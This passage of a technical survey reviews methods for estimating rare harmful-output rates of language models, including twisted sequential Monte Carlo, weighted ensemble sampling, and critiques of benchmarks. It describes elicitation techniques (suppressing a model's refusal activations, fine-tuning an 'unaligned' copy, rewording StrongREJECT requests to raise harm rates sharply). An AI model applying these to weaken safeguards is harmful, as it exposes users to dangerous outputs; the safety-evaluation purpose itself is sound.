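A critic that does badly in direct checks may still be a useful guide, because guided sampling corrects many of the critic's errors. Running a guided estimator on an event whose rate is already known from a much larger sample tests whether the critic is useful.

### A failure predictor trained on weaker agents

Uesato and colleagues tested the idea in 2018 on two simulated agents. One drives a car and fails if it hits a wall. The other controls a humanoid body and fails if it falls over. The evaluator chooses the starting condition (the shape of the track or the body's initial pose), and the rest is random. The humanoid agent trained for only 300,000 episodes and then fell about once in 110,000. Another 300,000 episodes would have produced about three falls, far too few to train a failure predictor.

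They trained the predictor on the agent's training logs instead, because the agent failed much more often when it was less skilled. The predictor is a neural network that takes a starting condition and a description of the agent, such as how far its training had progressed, and returns a failure probability $V$. To estimate the finished agent's failure rate, the evaluator draws random starting conditions and accepts each with probability $\sqrt{V}$, following the square-root rule. The agent runs only from accepted conditions, and each failure counts as $1/\sqrt{V}$. The evaluator then multiplies the average over all runs by the mean of $\sqrt{V}$ over a large set of starting conditions, which takes little computation because it requires the predictor but not the simulator.

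In the median case, random testing needed about 1,000 episodes to find a crash and 110,000 to find a fall. Choosing the starting conditions that the predictor scored as riskiest reduced these to 5 and 33 episodes. For the humanoid, a simpler method that restarted the agent from poses where it had fallen during training took 10,000 episodes, so the predictor had done much more than memorize past failures.

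Finding one failure is easier than estimating a rate, because a search can succeed by returning to the same weak point every time. Uesato and colleagues also report savings of several orders of magnitude for estimation, with runs that took minutes to hours instead of days.

The method assumes that weaker agents fail in ways related to the finished agent's failures. Suppose the failure probability is the product of a difficulty that depends only on the starting condition and a weakness that depends only on the agent. An agent that fails a thousand times as often as the finished one then provides a thousand times as many examples for learning the difficulty. The predictor may badly misjudge the finished agent's weakness, but that error is the same for every starting condition and cancels. For a language model, the natural counterparts of the weaker agents are versions from before safety training.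 A critic trained on them could learn about harm that safety training made rarer, but not about harm it introduced.

Corso and colleagues guide the randomness throughout a run, not only its starting condition. One of their methods uses reinforcement learning to estimate the probability of failure, then uses that estimate to update the proposal. The updated proposal produces more failures to learn from. They combine samples from several proposals to keep the search from settling on a single kind of failure.

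### Twisted sequential Monte Carlo

Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, apply a critic at every token of a language model's response. They call the critic a *twist*. As before, $V(s)$ is the critic's value at prefix $s$, and $c(s)$ is its average value one token ahead. In its basic form, the method works as follows:

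1. Start with $N$ copies of the prompt.
2. Extend each copy by one token, drawn with probability proportional to $p(u\mid s)\,V(s,u)$. The copy's weight is $c(s)$ after the first token and is multiplied by $c(s)/V(s)$ at each later one.
3. When the weights have become uneven, resample: draw $N$ partial responses from the current set with probabilities proportional to their weights, and give each one the average weight.
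4. When a response is finished, multiply its weight by $h(x)/V(x)$, which removes harmless responses and cancels the last value of the twist.
5. Report the average weight as the estimate of μ.

The estimate is right on average for any positive twist fixed in advance. The method differs from ordinary importance sampling in the resampling in step 3.

Resampling corrects the critic's error in the earlier two-branch example, where the critic rates B ten times too low. About half of the partial responses start with B, and one token later they are ten times as heavy as the others. Resampling then puts 91% of the responses in B, which is B's true share of the harm, and gives every response the same weight of about $1.10\times10^{-4}$, which is μ.

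Resampling therefore prevents errors from multiplying over the whole response. However, it can only copy partial responses that exist, so if the twist at B is so low that none of the $N$ copies goes there, it can't restore that branch.

A twist is an unnormalised critic. As with other guides, only the ratios between its values at prefixes of the same length matter, because a common factor cancels.

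Zhao and colleagues also use the weights to check how well a proposal covers its target. For a single response drawn from a proposal $q$, the average logarithm of the weight over the policy's own harmful responses is

$$\mathbb E_{x\sim p_h}\!\left[\log\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\right]=\log\mu+D(p_h\,\|\,q),$$

which is never below $\log\mu$. The logarithm of an ordinary importance-sampling estimate is never above $\log\mu$ on average. A large gap between the two means that the proposal neglects some of the harm, even if its own samples look fine. The catch is that the check needs genuine harmful responses from the policy, which are expensive to find.

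### Training a twist when harmful examples are scarce

Zhao and colleagues train the twist by contrast. One set of prefixes comes from harmful responses, in the proportions in which the policy produces them. The other comes from the twist's current idea of a harmful prefix, the distribution $\sigma_t(s)\propto p(s)V(s)$ over prefixes of length $t$. Training raises the twist on the first set and lowers it on the second:

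$$\sum_t\Bigl(\mathbb E_{p_h}\bigl[\nabla\log V(s_t)\bigr]-\mathbb E_{\sigma_t}\bigl[\nabla\log V(s_t)\bigr]\Bigr).$$

When the twist is proportional to ψ at every length, the two distributions are the same and the updates cancel.

Nobody can sample directly from either distribution, so the method approximates both by reweighting responses drawn from the current twisted model. That model is close to the policy at first, so when harm is rare, most early batches contain no harmful response. Xun, Johnson and colleagues (2026) point out in *PosteriorBench* that, with yes-or-no labels, an update from such a batch carries no information about the behaviour.

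A graded score can guide training before any harmful response appears. If a toxicity classifier gives one harmless story 0.001 and another 0.01, training can favour prefixes that lead to the second. The final estimate must still use the label, because averaging the scores can greatly overstate the harm probability. If one response in 100,000 is harmful and scores close to 1, and all the others score 0.001, the average score is about 0.001. That is a hundred times the harm probability, and nearly all of it comes from harmless responses.

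*Adaptive Multilevel Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (August 2026) is by some of the researchers who later applied weighted ensemble sampling to language models. According to Xun and colleagues, the method trains the twist in stages, towards samples with progressively higher classifier scores. If each stage were ten times rarer than the one before, five stages would lead from ordinary responses to an event with a probability of $10^{-5}$, and about a tenth of the sampler's outputs at the start of each stage would already reach the next one. Like splitting, this works only if harm has intermediate degrees that the classifier can recognise. Xun and colleagues left the method out of their comparison because they wanted to test behaviours with only a yes-or-no label, such as whether an agent tries to hack a website.

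Fan and colleagues use another source of examples in physical simulation. They train their twists on relaxations run in reverse, which have no obvious counterpart in text.

### Twists on events of known probability

Xun and colleagues built the most precise reference rates so far for testing such samplers. They drew 50 million responses from Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small open model, to each of 20 real user prompts, and searched all one billion responses for seven behaviours. These behaviours, such as profanity, a Chinese character or a mention of goblins, are stand-ins for harm. A text-matching rule can detect them exactly, so the rates are free of judge errors. The 21 resulting tasks have probabilities from $10^{-5}$ to $10^{-1}$. Each rate is based on at least 500 occurrences, which keeps its relative standard error below 5%.

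They trained a twist with yes-or-no labels and tested the twisted model without resampling, because the benchmark requires the exact probability of every response under the sampler. The results therefore measure the quality of the twist, not of the complete algorithm. Their measures include the divergence $D(p_h\,\|\,q_h)$, with each response's contribution capped at 50. Here $q_h$ is the distribution of the sampler's hits, which are the responses that show the behaviour.

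This divergence determines whether a sampler can beat counting. By the rule of Chatterjee and Diaconis, a sampler with a fraction $r$ of hits needs roughly $e^{D}/r$ samples, and counting needs $1/\mu$. The sampler is better only if

$$D(p_h\,\|\,q_h)<\log\frac{r}{\mu}.$$

At $\mu=10^{-5}$, a sampler that produces the rare output 10% of the time must have a divergence below 9.2 to beat counting, and one that always produces it must have a divergence below 11.5. On 12 of the tasks, after about 500,000 model runs for training, the twisted model's divergence averaged 15.5. The limit is no higher than about 11.5 on any task, so the twisted model must have been worse than counting on at least some of them.

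None of the published training methods, including several that fine-tune the whole model, was more efficient overall than a simple baseline that draws from the policy until it has enough hits and then fine-tunes the model on them. Zhao and colleagues had also found that fine-tuning on exact samples did as well as contrastive training or better, but they judged it less efficient because collecting the samples takes a lot of compute. Their twists learned from a graded score, and contrastive training lost its efficiency advantage when the labels were yes-or-no. Nearly all of the published methods' outright failures at this budget were on tasks with probabilities below $10^{-2}$, and most were below $10^{-4}$.

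Tests of these estimators should consider the compute used for training as carefully as the quality of the sampler. Xun and colleagues used 960 new samples to estimate each rate. With its largest budget, about four million model runs, the fine-tuning baseline had the lowest error of any method, but it was still wrong by a factor of about four on average. Three quarters of that budget went to ordinary draws from the policy, which contained 1,221 hits on the median task. Counting those hits would have given a relative error of about 3% on that task, and about 20% on the rarest task, which had about 30 hits.

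The same reasoning applies to any critic trained on harmful responses that the policy produced. If the training set contains $k$ such responses from a known number of draws, counting them already estimates the rate of harmful responses with a relative error of $1/\sqrt{k}$. Training the critic is worthwhile only if its training data takes less compute to produce than those draws, or if the evaluator can reuse the critic, for example on other prompts.

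The benchmark also tested Chatterjee and Diaconis's rule for how many samples are needed. Of 4,968 samplers that produced the behaviour often enough to qualify, 1,394 needed fewer than the 960 samples used, according to the rule. The median estimate from these 1,394 was only about 7% too low. The other samplers mostly underestimated the rate, and the error was larger for those that needed more samples. Xun and colleagues also tried two harmful behaviours that required a language model as judge, one of them encouraging a user to commit suicide. Both had rates above $10^{-4}$, but the responses could run to 2,048 tokens instead of 50, and every method tested did worse than on the main benchmark.

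### Weighted ensemble sampling

Liu and colleagues avoid training altogether. Weighted ensemble sampling, which researchers developed in the 1990s to simulate proteins binding together, is a form of splitting that draws every token from the policy itself. It maintains a fixed number $N$ of partial responses, called *walkers*, and each walker carries a share of the total probability. They all start from the bare prompt with a weight of $1/N$. At regular checkpoints, the algorithm does three things:

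1. It extends every walker to the checkpoint with tokens sampled from the policy, leaving the weights unchanged.
2. It sorts the walkers into bins with the help of some signal about where each response is heading.
3. It divides the $N$ places about equally among the occupied bins. Within a bin of total weight $W$ that receives $n$ places, it draws $n$ walkers with probabilities proportional to their weights and gives each a weight of $W/n$.

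After the last token, the estimate is the total weight of the harmful responses.

A bin with few walkers gains copies and a crowded one loses some, but each bin keeps its total weight. The estimate is right on average because each step preserves the expected value of $S=\sum_i w_i\,\psi(s_i)$, the harm probability that the walkers represent. At the prompt $S$ equals μ, and at the end it is the estimate. Extending a walker leaves $S$ unchanged on average because ψ at a prefix is the policy's average of ψ over the continuations. Resampling does too, because a walker of weight $w$ has $nw/W$ expected copies of weight $W/n$, so their expected total weight is $w$. The argument holds for any signal, any bins and any positive allocation of places to occupied bins, provided that the algorithm chooses them using only what it has already generated.

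The choices affect the variance instead. At checkpoint $k$, let $\pi_{k,b}$ be the policy's probability of producing a prefix in bin $b$, $\alpha_{k,b}$ the share of walkers given to that bin, and $H_{k,b}$ the variance of ψ at the next checkpoint among prefixes now in the bin. Liu and colleagues prove that for large $N$ the variance of the estimate is about $\sigma^2/N$, with

$$\sigma^2=\sum_k\sum_b\frac{\pi_{k,b}^2}{\alpha_{k,b}}\,H_{k,b}.$$

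For counting, $\mu(1-\mu)$ replaces $\sigma^2$, so the gain over counting is $\mu(1-\mu)/\sigma^2$. A good signal doesn't have to predict ψ itself, as long as it puts prefixes with similar ψ in the same bin, which makes $H$ small.

In the two-branch example, suppose there are 1,000 walkers and one checkpoint, after the first token. About 990 walkers start with A and 10 with B. If each token has its own bin, equal allocation leaves 500 walkers at each. Each walker at B then weighs $2\times10^{-5}$ instead of $10^{-3}$, and on average about five walkers end in harm through B instead of 0.1. The formula gives a gain of 4.9. The best allocation, with $\alpha$ proportional to $\pi\sqrt{H}$, would put 24% of the walkers at B and raise the gain to 6.1. Exact square-root tilting of the first token gave 6.4. The remaining difference arises because weighted ensemble sampling still relies on the policy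 to sample B, and the number of walkers that reach B this way varies from run to run.

An estimator guided by a useless signal does worse than counting. If the bins are random, each checkpoint discards some walkers and duplicates others arbitrarily, which adds noise to the estimate.

### Toxic stories at a rate of about one in 80,000

Liu and colleagues tested the method on TinyStories-33M, a very small model that writes children's stories, and used a toxicity classifier to judge its outputs. For the prompt in their main comparison, they estimated a reference rate of $1.24\times10^{-5}$ from 1,048,576 ordinary samples. They then ran each method repeatedly with 14,336 samples.

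Liu and colleagues compared several signals for sorting walkers. The simplest is the toxicity classifier's score of the unfinished story, which is of little use early on because it measures what the story already contains. The better versions first grouped stories by the model's hidden states, then switched to the toxicity score at the eighth checkpoint. They also tested twisted sequential Monte Carlo and the activation-steering method of Angell and colleagues. They do not state the gain for those two methods, so the values marked with an asterisk come from applying their formula to the reported spread.

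| Method | Mean estimate ($\times10^{-5}$) | Standard deviation between runs ($\times10^{-5}$) | Toxic share of samples | Runs with an estimate of zero | Gain over counting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twisted sequential Monte Carlo | 1.37 | 4.31 | 44.7% | 12.5% | 0.47* |
| Activation steering | 1.67 | 3.72 | 45.0% | 10.9% | 0.62* |
| Weighted ensemble, random bins | 2.14 | 7.00 | 0.1% | 91.2% | 0.18 |
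| Weighted ensemble, toxicity score only | 1.86 | 4.79 | 97.3% | 5.9% | 0.38 |
| Weighted ensemble, layer 3 (last token), then score | 1.19 | 2.93 | 54.0% | 8.8% | 1.01 |
| Weighted ensemble, layer 3 and final layer, then score | 1.25 | 2.07 | 53.8% | 5.9% | 2.02 |
| Weighted ensemble, layer 4 (all tokens), then score | 1.29 | 2.00 | 76.7% | 2.9% | 2.16 |

The data are far too noisy to support the 1.0% error that Liu and colleagues emphasise for the mean estimate from one version of their method. The standard deviation between runs for this version was $2.07\times10^{-5}$, so the mean of 40 runs has a standard error of about $3.3\times10^{-6}$, roughly a quarter of the estimate. (The shares of weighted ensemble sampling runs that gave an estimate of zero fit 34 runs better than the stated 40, which would make the standard error slightly larger.) The reference is no more certain, since it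 is based on 13 toxic stories and its 95% confidence interval is about $0.7\times10^{-5}$ to $2.1\times10^{-5}$. An estimate within 1% of it is mostly luck, and the table's mean estimates can't be used to rank the methods.

The gain is a better basis for comparison because it measures the spread between runs. The best signal reduces the number of samples needed for a 10% relative error from about 8.1 million to 3.7 million. This would be a worthwhile but modest reduction, and it is uncertain because a few runs with large estimates account for most of the spread. Even for plain counting, a variance computed from 40 runs of this size would typically be off by about 44%. The versions in the table were also selected from a larger set, which tends to make the best of them look better than it is.

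An estimator can produce many harmful samples and still be imprecise. With the toxicity score alone as the signal, 97% of the final stories were toxic and few runs returned zero, but the estimate was noisier than counting. Most of those stories probably descended from a few early prefixes, so they carried much less information than the same number of independent stories would. The effective sample size did not reveal this problem, since it was nearly the same for the toxicity score alone (751) and the best signal (752), and was highest for random bins (4,085).

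### Harmful requests to a larger model

Liu and colleagues also tested Llama-3.1-8B on harmful requests from StrongREJECT, with 1,024 samples per run and five runs per method. In this test, the "hybrid" signal is the final layer's hidden states with the benchmark's harm score appended. Each reference rate comes from 10,000 ordinary samples. The table gives the mean and standard deviation across runs, in units of $10^{-3}$. The last column gives the standard deviation that counting would have with 1,024 samples.

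| Category of request | Reference | Twisted sequential Monte Carlo | Activation steering | Weighted ensemble, score only | Weighted ensemble, hybrid | Spread of counting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disinformation | 25.9 | 11.8 ± 5.4 | 17.9 ± 6.3 | 17.7 ± 4.1 | 22.3 ± 5.2 | 5.0 |
| Hate and harassment | 37.9 | 7.9 ± 4.2 | 21.3 ± 7.2 | 20.6 ± 11.8 | 31.9 ± 7.6 | 6.0 |
| Illegal goods | 2.5 | 0 | 5.7 ± 1.3 | 4.0 ± 1.5 | 3.1 ± 0.7 | 1.6 |

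The hybrid version's mean was closest to the reference in all three categories. But for the first two, its spread was no smaller than counting's, which is unsurprising for events that happen in 3% or 4% of responses. Its spread was clearly smaller only for illegal goods, the rarest of the three, and five runs are too few to measure the difference well.

Twisted sequential Monte Carlo did very badly. For disinformation, its mean was almost six standard errors below the reference, which is typical of a proposal that misses most of the harm. Its samples were also harmful less often than the model's ordinary responses (1.6% against 2.6% for disinformation, and 1.2% against 3.8% for hate and harassment). The twist is supposed to steer samples toward harm, so this comparison probably reflects poor training more than a limit of the method. The activation-steering results also look much weaker than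 those of Angell and colleagues, who report matching brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

Weighted ensemble sampling took less time than the competing methods on comparable hardware, because it has no proposal to train. The hybrid signal requires the model's hidden states, which outsiders can't access for closed models. They could still sort walkers by the harm score alone, though with more noise.

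### Reusing samples when the definition of harm changes

When developers revise their definition of harm, old samples may become less useful, because a proposal aimed at one kind of harm rarely produces other kinds. The ideal proposal for the old definition never produces responses that only the new definition counts as harmful, so reweighting its samples misses all of the harm that the new definition adds.

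Weighted ensemble sampling has no such gap, because every token comes from the policy. The weighted responses represent the policy's whole distribution, so an evaluator can relabel the finished responses under the new definition, add up the weights again, and get an estimate that is still right on average.

Liu and colleagues tested this with another story prompt. They ran each method for stories with a toxicity score of at least 5, then reused the samples with lower thresholds.

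| Threshold | Reference | Twisted sequential Monte Carlo | Activation steering | Weighted ensemble, layer 4, then score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (original) | $4.39\times10^{-5}$ | $4.72\times10^{-5}$ | $4.53\times10^{-5}$ | $4.23\times10^{-5}$ |
| 4.5 | $6.58\times10^{-5}$ | $5.53\times10^{-5}$ | $5.25\times10^{-5}$ | $6.77\times10^{-5}$ |
| 4 | $1.22\times10^{-4}$ | $7.65\times10^{-5}$ | $7.79\times10^{-5}$ | $1.21\times10^{-4}$ |
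| 3 | $2.89\times10^{-4}$ | $1.13\times10^{-4}$ | $1.21\times10^{-4}$ | $2.85\times10^{-4}$ |

These differences are too large to be noise in the reference, which at the lowest threshold is based on about 300 toxic stories. Lowering the threshold from 5 to 3 raised the true rate by about $2.5\times10^{-4}$. The estimate from twisted sequential Monte Carlo rose by roughly a quarter of that amount, while the estimate from weighted ensemble sampling rose by almost all of it.

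The test favoured weighted ensemble sampling, since the new events were milder versions of the old one and the same score had guided the walkers towards both. A revision might instead add an unrelated kind of harm, such as dangerous medical advice. The old run would have given those responses ordinary scores and kept only a few walkers for them, each with a large weight. The new estimate would still be right on average, but it could easily be noisier than counting. Proposal-based methods can get similar protection from defensive importance sampling, which draws a fixed share of the samples from the policy.

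## Tests of estimators that need no critic

An evaluator can make harmful responses more common without predicting harm from a prefix. Angell and colleagues weaken the model's tendency to refuse. Yang and colleagues retrain a copy of the model until it produces the event often. In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) repeatedly rewrite the ends of responses and favour rewrites with more extreme scores. All three methods still need some signal of what the event looks like. Only Angell and colleagues tested their method on harmful requests.

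### A steered copy of the model

Angell and colleagues find a pattern in the model's internal activations that accompanies refusal, and suppress it by an adjustable amount. Stronger suppression produces more harmful outputs but moves the proposal further from the original model, which makes the importance weights more uneven. Two other settings keep the proposal close to the original model.

One setting mixes the two models' probabilities at every token, giving the original model a share α. Every token the original model can choose then keeps at least α times its original probability, which guarantees overlap. Defensive importance sampling gives a much stronger guarantee because it chooses between the models once per response. With α at 0.1, it caps every weight at 10, while mixing token by token caps the weight of a 20-token response only at $10^{20}$.

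In the other setting, the steered model writes the first $t$ tokens and the original model finishes the response, so only the first $t$ probability ratios enter the weight. In the earlier calculation, a spread of 0.2 per token over 500 tokens cut the effective sample size to about two billionths of the actual one. Steering only the first 20 tokens would reduce it only to 45% of the actual one. However, the original model may go back to refusing after the switch.

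Angell and colleagues choose all three settings, together written φ, with the cross-entropy method. It looks for the proposal $q_\phi$ with the smallest divergence from the policy's own harmful responses:

$$D(p_h\,\|\,q_\phi)=\text{constant}-\frac{1}{\mu}\,\mathbb E_{x\sim p}\bigl[h(x)\log q_\phi(x)\bigr].$$

By the rule of Chatterjee and Diaconis, the settings with the smallest divergence should need the fewest samples. Neither μ nor the constant affects which settings are best. The evaluator can therefore draw responses under randomly chosen settings, reweight them to estimate the expectation, and score every other combination of settings without sampling again.

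Angell and colleagues ran this search on 10% of their queries and used the winning settings for all of them. Their formula omits the factor $1/\mu$, so a query with a harm probability of $10^{-2}$ influences the choice a thousand times as much as one with a probability of $10^{-5}$. The chosen proposal may therefore work better for queries where harm is fairly common than for those that most need importance sampling.

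In the main test, Angell and colleagues drew 1,000 responses from the proposal for each of the 313 StrongREJECT queries and compared the estimates with the harmful share of 10,000 ordinary responses. For all five models, most estimates were close to that share. They report that their method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than counting, and that 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities around $10^{-4}$. For every model, the chosen settings gave a lower mean squared error than the other steering strengths they tried.

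They also estimated rates of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and hallucination (inventing facts) in two models, using 20 harmless but leading questions for each. A larger language model judged the responses. Importance sampling was at least as accurate as counting at every sample size, and its advantage was greater for sycophancy, the rarer behavior.

### What 10,000 ordinary responses can confirm

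The reference rates are too imprecise to confirm that an estimator is accurate at $10^{-4}$. At that probability, a sample of 10,000 responses contains one harmful response on average, and 37% of such samples contain none. Angell and colleagues excluded queries with a reference rate of zero, which distorts the comparison further. A query with a harm probability of $10^{-5}$ has about a 10% chance of staying in the test, and if it stays, its reference rate is at least ten times too high.

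The treatment of zeros also affects the reported savings. The comparison uses the logarithm of the ratio of the estimate to the reference, which is undefined when the estimate is zero, so Angell and colleagues raised all estimates below $10^{-6}$ to that value. With 500 ordinary samples at a harm probability of $10^{-4}$, counting gives zero 95% of the time, and each zero counts as an error of two orders of magnitude. A floor of $10^{-5}$ would have reduced that error to one order of magnitude. The evidence for the method is therefore good at about $10^{-3}$ and above, and only suggestive below that. When Liu and colleagues tested activation steering on toxic stories with a probability of about $10^{-5}$, its estimates varied more between runs than estimates from counting would have.

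Some of the published estimates are far too small for the references to check. For one StrongREJECT query, the estimate was $5.0\times10^{-12}$ for Phi-4 and zero for Qwen2.5-7B. A proposal that misses most of the harm would produce such values, so they could be wrong by many orders of magnitude. The zero does not provide an upper bound on the policy's harm probability, because harmless responses from a proposal bound only the proposal's harm probability.

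### Reworded prompts and unseen queries

Estimates that take less compute make it practical to study many prompts. Angell and colleagues asked another model, Grok-3, for 25 ordinary rewordings of each query. Grok-3 refused for four queries, leaving 7,725 rewordings of 309 queries. As in the earlier example about xenophobic attitudes, the estimated harm probability often changed by several orders of magnitude between versions of the same query.

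Choosing the highest of 25 noisy estimates tends to exaggerate the effect of rewording, so Angell and colleagues checked it with fresh ordinary samples. For each query in a subset of 100, they drew 100 responses to the original wording and 100 to the rewording with the highest estimate. The share of queries with at least one harmful response rose from 11% to 61% for Llama-3.1-8B, from 5% to 31% for Phi-4 and from 17% to 64% for Qwen2.5-7B. These increases are strong evidence that wording matters because they do not depend on the importance weights.

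They then asked how well the risks of tested prompts predict the worst risk among new ones. Let $F(\tau)$ be the share of prompts with a harm probability of at most τ. If prompts arrive independently, the chance that at least one of $n$ new prompts exceeds τ is

$$\Pr\Bigl[\max_{i\le n}\mu_i>\tau\Bigr]=1-F(\tau)^n.$$

Angell and colleagues estimated $F$ from 30% of the rewordings and predicted the maximum risk in the other 70%. The predictions were accurate, but the test was easy. If they split the rewordings at random, as their description implies, a query had only about a one in 7,500 chance of having all 25 of its versions in the 70%, so nearly every prompt there was a rewording of a query already used to estimate $F$. Keeping all versions of a query on the same side of the split would have tested whether the forecast extends to new queries.

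The formula also cannot predict risks above the highest one measured. If none of about 2,300 tested prompts exceeds τ, the estimated $F(\tau)$ is 1 and the forecast is zero for any number of new prompts. But the true share above τ could be as high as 0.13% at 95% confidence, and at that share another 2,300 prompts would have a 95% chance of including at least one above τ.

Forecasting for many more prompts than were tested requires an assumption about the shape of the tail, which extreme value theory provides. For many underlying distributions, the distribution of the maximum of many independent draws, suitably rescaled, approaches a member of one of three standard families. An evaluator can fit the upper end of the measured risks and extrapolate. Suppose 1% of tested prompts have a harm probability above $10^{-6}$ and 0.1% have one above $10^{-5}$. If the pattern continues, one prompt in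 100,000 will have a harm probability above $10^{-3}$.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) used this theory to extrapolate from a small set of test prompts to a much larger set for Claude models. Angell and colleagues explain that measuring each prompt's harm probability by repeated sampling took too much compute, so Jones and colleagues used the probability of specific responses written in advance instead. If such a response is harmful, its probability is a lower bound on μ, but it may be far below μ because the model could give the same help in many other wordings. The forecast also fails if new prompts include a dangerous kind that was absent from the test set, even if the curve fits well.

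### Training a proposal without harmful examples

Choosing the settings for steering still requires harmful responses, which are hard to find when their rate is very low. Yang and colleagues designed *Iterative Unalignment* to work without them. Its proposal is a copy of the model with slightly different weights, so training can change how the copy chooses every token in the response.

Yang and colleagues considered learning a score from sampled responses instead, but rejected the idea. The score must separate harmful from harmless responses exactly if a threshold on it defines the event. If the score also guides the search, it must give useful intermediate values to prefixes and to responses where the event does not occur. Ordinary sampling produces few positive examples, and they give little guidance for learning a score that does either.

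This argument is convincing when all the training data come from the policy itself. It is weaker when the evaluator has a graded measure of harm or data from models that fail more often, as Uesato and colleagues had for simulated driving and walking. Also, a critic used only as a guide doesn't have to define the event, because a judge can still label the finished responses.

Iterative Unalignment guides training with a *surrogate*, a differentiable quantity that tends to rise as the event becomes more likely. If the event is that a chosen token appears anywhere in the response, the surrogate is the log-probability that the proposal gives this token, averaged over steps. Training can increase that average even if the token never appears.

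If the surrogate also rewards harmless responses, it only wastes samples. Missing some of the harmful responses is much more serious, because training may then make them even rarer under the proposal. Yang and colleagues therefore suggest using a necessary condition of the event as the surrogate. For example, if the event is an agent gaining extra permissions and then deleting data, the surrogate could reward any attempt at deletion. They tested imperfect surrogates by training a proposal for one token and using it to estimate the rates of related events. The error grew both when the event allowed alternative tokens and when it required additional ones.

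The variance of the estimate shows what training has to balance. Let $r$ be the share of the proposal's responses in which the event occurs, and let $\chi^2$ measure how unevenly the proposal covers the different ways it can occur. For $N$ samples, the squared relative error is

$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}(\hat\mu)}{\mu^2}=\frac{1}{N}\left[\frac{1-r}{r}+\frac{\chi^2}{r}\right].$$

If the event occurs in 30% of the proposal's responses and the coverage is perfectly even, reaching a 10% relative error takes about 230 samples, however small μ is. If the coverage is uneven, with a $\chi^2$ of 9, it takes about 3,200.

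Training therefore rewards the surrogate and penalises divergence from the original model. The natural penalty would be $\chi^2$, but its largest contributions come from responses that the proposal rarely produces, so a training batch would usually miss them. Yang and colleagues instead use the KL divergence of the proposal from the original model, calculated over the whole vocabulary at every prefix the proposal visits. This divergence increases when the proposal concentrates too heavily on certain responses, and those responses do appear in the batch.

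The program adjusts the strength of the penalty to keep the ratio of effective to actual sample size near a target. While fewer than 10% of the responses in a batch show the event, it computes this ratio over the whole batch, and the target is 0.005. After that, it uses only the responses that show the event, and the target is 0.1, which corresponds to a $\chi^2$ of 9. The program strengthens the penalty when the ratio is below the target and weakens it when the ratio is above.

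With the published settings, this feedback does little except weaken the penalty. In a batch of 128 responses, the ratio cannot fall below 1/128, or 0.0078, so it always exceeds the first target and the penalty can only weaken. In the second phase, the penalty can rise by at most 0.1% per step, or about 35% over 300 steps. In practice, the penalty starts strong and then weakens, more slowly when the weights are uneven.

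### Results down to one in a billion

Yang and colleagues tested 319 events on GPT-2 Small and on Gemma-2, an open model from Google with about 2.6 billion parameters. None was a real harm. For 246 events, a chosen token had to appear in a response of 10 to 50 tokens. Ten events required three chosen tokens, either in a fixed order or in any order. The other 63 used a simple profanity classifier that adds up a score for each word.

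They measured accuracy in orders of magnitude and required 95% of estimates to be within a factor of ten of the reference. Counting meets this standard with about $3/\mu$ samples, roughly the number needed to see the event at least once in 95% of runs. Each row of the table gives averages over ten single-token events with probabilities between $10^{-8}$ and $10^{-7}$. The last column includes training. The Gemma-2 figure marked with an asterisk is calculated from the published sample counts and running times.

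| Model and response length | Samples needed by counting | Samples needed after training | Overall saving in computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, 10 tokens | $8.7\times10^{7}$ | 349 | 1,750 times |
| GPT-2 Small, 30 tokens | $7.7\times10^{7}$ | 255 | 1,660 times |
| GPT-2 Small, 50 tokens | $9.2\times10^{7}$ | 1,103 | 949 times |
| Gemma-2, 10 tokens | $1.35\times10^{8}$ | 1,445 | about 2,400 times* |

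For the GPT-2 events in the table, the method was on average more than 800 times faster than counting, even when 95% of estimates had to be within a factor of about three. For the 50-token responses, it took about 37 minutes per event, compared with about 25 days for counting.

These gains are large, but the accuracy standard is loose. With 128 samples per estimate, the average 95th-percentile error for the rarest GPT-2 events was 1.17 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 15. If the event occurred in 30% of samples and $\chi^2$ were 9, the relative standard error would be only about 50%, so the real weights probably vary more than the effective sample size implies. The measure also excludes the worst 5% of runs, which may contain all of the rare, very large overestimates.

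The reference rates are far more precise than those of Angell and colleagues because a chosen token has a useful property: the model states its probability at every step. Instead of waiting for token $v$ to appear, Yang and colleagues added up its probability at each step of an ordinary response until its first appearance:

$$\hat\mu=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{t=1}^{T} p(v\mid s_{i,t-1})\,\mathbf 1\bigl[v\text{ has not yet appeared in response }i\bigr].$$

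About a million responses gave a relative standard error of 0.74% for the rarest 50-token GPT-2 event, which has a probability of $4.0\times10^{-9}$. Since the error shrinks with the square root of the number of responses, a 10% error would take about 5,600 ordinary responses. The reference method is therefore itself an excellent estimator for these events. It needs no training and covers every token in the vocabulary at once. Yang and colleagues did not give this advantage to any of the methods they tested, because real harms have no such formula. The savings from those methods are relative to counting rather than to the best available method for these events.

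Events that require several tokens are a harder and more realistic test, because they can happen in more ways. The following results are for ten-token responses from GPT-2 Small.

| Event | Reference probability | Samples needed by counting | Samples needed after training | Overall saving in computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three tokens in order | $2.6\times10^{-3}$ | 1,156 | 96 | 0.017 times |
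| Three tokens in order | $3.0\times10^{-5}$ | 99,215 | 256 | 1.4 times |
| Three tokens in order | $1.25\times10^{-6}$ | 2,402,465 | 1,152 | 35 times |
| Three tokens in any order | $6.6\times10^{-3}$ | 455 | 256 | 0.007 times |
| Three tokens in any order | $8.1\times10^{-5}$ | 37,162 | 640 | 0.56 times |
| Three tokens in any order | $3.7\times10^{-6}$ | 804,821 | 4,096 | 11 times |

Training a proposal for one single-token event at this length takes as much computation as generating about 46,000 ordinary responses. The method is therefore worthwhile only when the event is rare or when counting would take a lot of computation to reach the desired accuracy. The profanity test shows the same limit. For text that the classifier rated above 0.999, the method with GPT-2 needed 64 samples after training, while counting needed about 35,000. But according to the published running times, training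 alone would have taken longer than counting.

Training with the surrogate also did much better than reinforcing responses that happened to come close to the event. Yang and colleagues applied the standard cross-entropy method to the same kind of weight changes. For three tokens with probabilities between $2\times10^{-6}$ and $6\times10^{-4}$, this method made the event 1.4 to 8.8 times as common, but two of these figures are each based on a single occurrence. Iterative Unalignment produced the same three tokens in 17% to 62% of responses.

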